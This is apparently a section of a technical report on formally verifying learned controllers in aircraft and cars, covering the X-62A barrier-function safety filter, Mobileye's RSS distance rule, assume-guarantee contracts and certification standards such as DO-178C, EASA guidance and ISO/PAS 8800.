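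The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controls. Learned controllers were flying it by early 2023, when DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from simulation. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. These flights were tests under human supervision, without a published proof.

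A filter with proofs was tested on the X-62A in a separate set of flights in September 2024, with a human at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, called Guardrails. It works like the backup barrier functions described earlier, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup, and h is the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated turn. The filter mixes the backup's command with the pilot's, giving the backup a share of e^(−βh), where β is a number the engineers choose. If β makes the share one half when the margin is 100 feet, the share is a quarter at 200 feet, and at zero margin the backup has full control. If the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, a backup share of a quarter gives 0.75 g.

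Backup barrier filters usually also compute how h changes with each state variable, which scales poorly to larger models such as this eight-variable one. The mixing needs only h. Singletary and colleagues prove that h never becomes negative, whatever the pilot does, if it is not negative at the start and the backup can keep the aircraft safe from where the backup manoeuvre ends. The theorem applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and simplifies how the aircraft responds to commands.

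Pilots flew 14 test points in five flights and tried to break the limits. Various combinations of limits required the aircraft to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, on one side of a boundary, and between 0.2 and 4 g. It stayed within the altitude limits and did not cross the boundary. It exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft overshoots a command and the model does not. When the pilot kept pushing against the minimum altitude, the aircraft bounced gently, since the filter always left the pilot some control.

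In these flights, the filter supervised a person, not a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already combined a related filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A built from flight data.

In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live infrared data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Even if all 27 went as planned, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%. A parallel programme put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but the announcement, EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not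 describe how the rules work or how well they performed. A human safety pilot still flies on every test, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

A filter of this kind is useful only if it is easier to verify than the controller it supervises, as is clearly the case for altitude limits. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the question of whether this also holds for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The design uses several different conventional monitors, and it must also avoid stopping the aircraft on the runway unnecessarily, which is itself a hazard.

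### Checked software in cars and robots

Formal tools have worked better on the software around a learned component than on the component itself. In DARPA's HACMS project, Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter whose mission computer ran on the verified seL4 kernel. Security testers who already controlled one program on the computer could not break into the others. The proof covered the isolation between programs, not whether the helicopter would avoid terrain.

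Michaela Klauck of Bosch described the company's experience in a talk summarised by Jansen and colleagues. Her team used search-based testing, a form of falsification, on automated driving functions. They also developed vTSL, a language in which end users can write robot task specifications that tools can verify. In a third project, a program generated a formal model from the code of an autonomous car's behaviour planner, the part that decides whether to change lanes or cross a junction. Engineers could then run a model checker on the model during development to prove properties of the planner's decisions, assuming the planner receives correct information about the road. These were industrial research projects, and Klauck said that recurring problems still often keep formal methods out of practical use.

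The behaviour planner is a good target for model checking. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that a simple one may have fewer than five states, but handling the corner cases found in testing can require three interacting state machines with over 20 states each. Together these have more than 8,000 combinations of states, which is too many for a person to inspect but few for a model checker.

The difficulty comes from the variables attached to the states, such as timers and sensor readings, because each one multiplies the number of cases. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), which covers a vehicle control system, identifies this growth in cases as the main obstacle. The team used bounded model checking, which examines every run up to a chosen number of steps. This method is very good at finding bugs that appear early, but a clean result does not rule out later faults unless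 engineers can show that the bound is long enough.

### Mobileye's rule for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2c)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the strongest acceleration the rear car might apply before it responds. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

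Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². While it is responding, the rear car travels at most 10.25 m and reaches at most 21 m/s. It then needs 36.75 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m, or 1.1 seconds at 20 m/s. If the front car is standing still, the last term is zero and the rule is the same as the KeYmaera X proof's test for when the braking car may accelerate.

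The proof starts at the moment the gap shrinks to d. In the worst case the rule allows, the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car accelerates until it responds. The cars then stop just touching, and any milder behaviour leaves more room. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to d, so the proof covers trips of any length. Mobileye's researchers added similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden pedestrians, and argued that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues in Japan later extended the proofs to manoeuvres with a goal, such as pulling over onto the hard shoulder.

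The argument depends on other drivers behaving reasonably. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², which good tyres on a dry road can achieve, the rear car needs a gap of 27 m. At 22 m it could hit the front car at about 7.7 m/s. A driver may also cut in 8 m ahead and brake at once, which leaves no time to restore the gap. RSS then classifies the other driver as responsible. RSS guarantees that the car does not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that nobody collides with it.

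More cautious values reduce this weakness but require a longer gap. With c = 10 and b = 4, the distance at 20 m/s grows from 22 m to 45 m, and on a busy motorway other cars would keep moving into the gap. Choosing the values therefore means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be settled by the proof. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users but does not set the values.

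### Joining guarantees about parts

A car maker usually has separate evidence about the camera, the planner and the brakes. Assume-guarantee contracts are a way to combine it. Each contract has the form "if A holds, this part ensures G". For the braking car at 20 m/s, three contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Visibility of at least 100 m | The estimated distance is at most 10% too high |
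| Brakes | A dry road and sound brake pads | At least 6 m/s² of braking |
| Planner | The two guarantees above | The car stops before the obstacle |

The planner meets its contract if it brakes whenever the estimated distance is 38.9 m or less, the threshold calculated earlier for a 10% error. Other parts of the car guarantee everything the planner assumes, so the only assumptions left are good visibility, a dry road and sound brake pads. Under those conditions, the car stops in time. Engineers can check each contract with a different method, for example statistics for the camera and a theorem prover for the planner. If the camera's and the brakes' guarantees each fail on at most one approach in a thousand, the car fails to stop in time on at most two in a thousand, whether or not the failures are related.

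Contracts can also depend on each other. For example, the camera may be reliable only below 30 m/s, because faster motion blurs the image, while the planner keeps the car below 30 m/s only if the camera is reliable. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning here by using induction over time. If they show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each holds at the next step if the other has held so far, then both hold at every step.

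Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how Neary and colleagues applied this to reinforcement learning. The framework plans with a simple model of the whole task and derives a requirement for each learned skill, so engineers can train and test the skills separately.

If one assumption is false, the conclusion no longer follows. On the wet road from the earlier examples, the car needs 40 m to stop, so braking at 38.9 m is too late even with a perfect distance estimate. Every part still meets its contract, because the brakes' contract does not cover wet roads, and tests of the separate parts would all still pass.

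The vehicle described earlier that stuttered in the middle of an intersection failed in the same way. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, analysis traced the failure to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths, not to an inherent flaw in the software design. The steering controller could follow a path only if it was gentle enough, and the planner was not required to produce such paths. Writing the contracts down would have exposed the missing guarantee before the vehicle drove.

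### What a software update does to a proof

A proof about a neural network applies only to the exact weights that were verified. If retraining changes any weight in the camera network, engineers have to run the verifier again. For the simulated braking car with colour images, that takes hundreds of GPU-hours per version, and a developer may release many versions a year.

Contracts limit how much work must be repeated after an update. If the new camera network still overestimates by at most 10%, the rest of the argument still holds. If the figure rises to 12%, the planner must brake at an estimated 39.6 m, and its contract must be checked again. With a symbolic proof, like those from KeYmaera X, this check only requires substituting the new number. But an update can also change something that no contract covers, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that a change in one component can cause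 faults in its interaction with others.

Safety filters reduce the work further, because engineers can change the controller without touching the filter. On the X-62A, they changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, and nobody could have produced a new proof of the whole system after each change. With a proven filter, they would need a new proof only when the filter, its backup manoeuvre or the aircraft itself changed. For instance, a heavy new sensor pod could alter how the aircraft responds and so invalidate the filter's model.

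Wongpiromsarn and colleagues propose that certification should follow the same pattern. In what they call dynamic certification, a regulator approves a system for particular pairs of use and context, such as carrying passengers on uncongested streets. When the system changes, the developer documents and tests the change and checks that the earlier guarantees still hold. This is more realistic than a single approval, but the regulator must keep staff on a case for as long as the product is in use.

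### What certifiers ask for

Aviation regulators accept proofs about conventional software. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has had a formal methods supplement, DO-333, since 2011. Under the supplement, developers can replace some tests with formal analysis. Neither document was written for learned components.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) fills part of the gap with a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A developer has to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the network generalises, and that its output stays stable when the input changes slightly. Formal methods are one accepted way to show this stability. In November 2025 EASA proposed official rules and guidance that build on this work.

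EASA also studied formal methods directly in ForMuLA, a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft bearing will last. The team checked, for example, that small sensor errors change the estimate only slightly, and that signs of more wear never lead to a longer predicted life. The study concluded that formal methods can support several of EASA's objectives. However, the network only gives maintenance advice and does not control the aircraft.

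The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. Its drafts describe a process from collecting data to installing the finished model, and cover models whose training ends before use. They do not require formal proof. Since the installed model is also ordinary software, developers can still apply the existing rules on formal analysis to that software.

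ASTM F3269-21, a standard for run-time assurance, lets engineers bound the behaviour of a complex function with a monitor and a backup assured by conventional means. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until researchers can prove more about neural networks.

For cars, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest risk levels, but manufacturers can choose other methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car standards to AI. Manufacturers have to argue that the AI component is safe enough, with evidence about its data, testing and behaviour after release. A proof can be part of that evidence.

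Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. The duties do apply directly to some other uses, such as AI safety components in road traffic management. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. Which duties apply to a robot depends on the product law it falls under. The Act requires accuracy and robustness but does not mention formal proof.

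| Document | Applies to | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Conventional aircraft software | Accepted in place of some tests |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Accepted, not required |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aviation products with trained models | Not required in drafts |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Can serve as evidence, not required |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, with cars and aircraft covered indirectly | Unmentioned |

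None of these documents requires a proof for a learned component, so a company that can pass with tests and a well-organised argument has little reason to pay for one unless the proof would replace more expensive tests.

### The practitioners' objections

Engineers who decline to use formal methods usually cite the cost first, then the shortage of people who can do the work. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, answers that choosing the right level of detail and the right properties takes about as much skill as designing good tests or simulations. This is fair for model checking a planner, but less convincing for the hybrid system theorem that took a human expert three days to prove, although language models now write some proofs of this kind.

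Companies can also start without proofs, by writing requirements precisely. Luckcuck notes that this was the most common use of formal methods in a survey of industrial projects. The tool FRET lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic. Engineers can then find contradictory requirements before anyone writes code.

The results can also be hard to read. A counterexample may be a path through thousands of states, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues acknowledge that such output is often too complex for people to understand. Researchers are developing tools that describe counterexamples in ordinary sentences, and Bosch tested explanations of verification results on its own engineers in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023).

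Another objection is that models differ too much from reality for a proof to matter. Luckcuck treats this reality gap as perhaps the biggest challenge outside the system itself, but points out that simulation has the same gap and is still useful. In one study he cites, a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. That result supports using simple models to find software faults, but it does not show that they can predict physical behavior such as braking on ice.

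Regulators' unfamiliarity with formal evidence is a weaker objection in aviation than in the car industry, because aviation has had DO-333 for 15 years. Yet aerospace companies have also been slow to adopt formal methods. In a talk abstract for CAV's July 2026 workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace wrote that large technology companies use formal methods at scale while barriers remain for defence and aerospace firms. Collins is working on more usable tools under a DARPA programme called PROVERS, and compositional reasoning, the approach behind contracts, is a central technique. If this work succeeds, proofs would take less effort, but regulators would still have to decide how much testing a proof about a learned component can replace.
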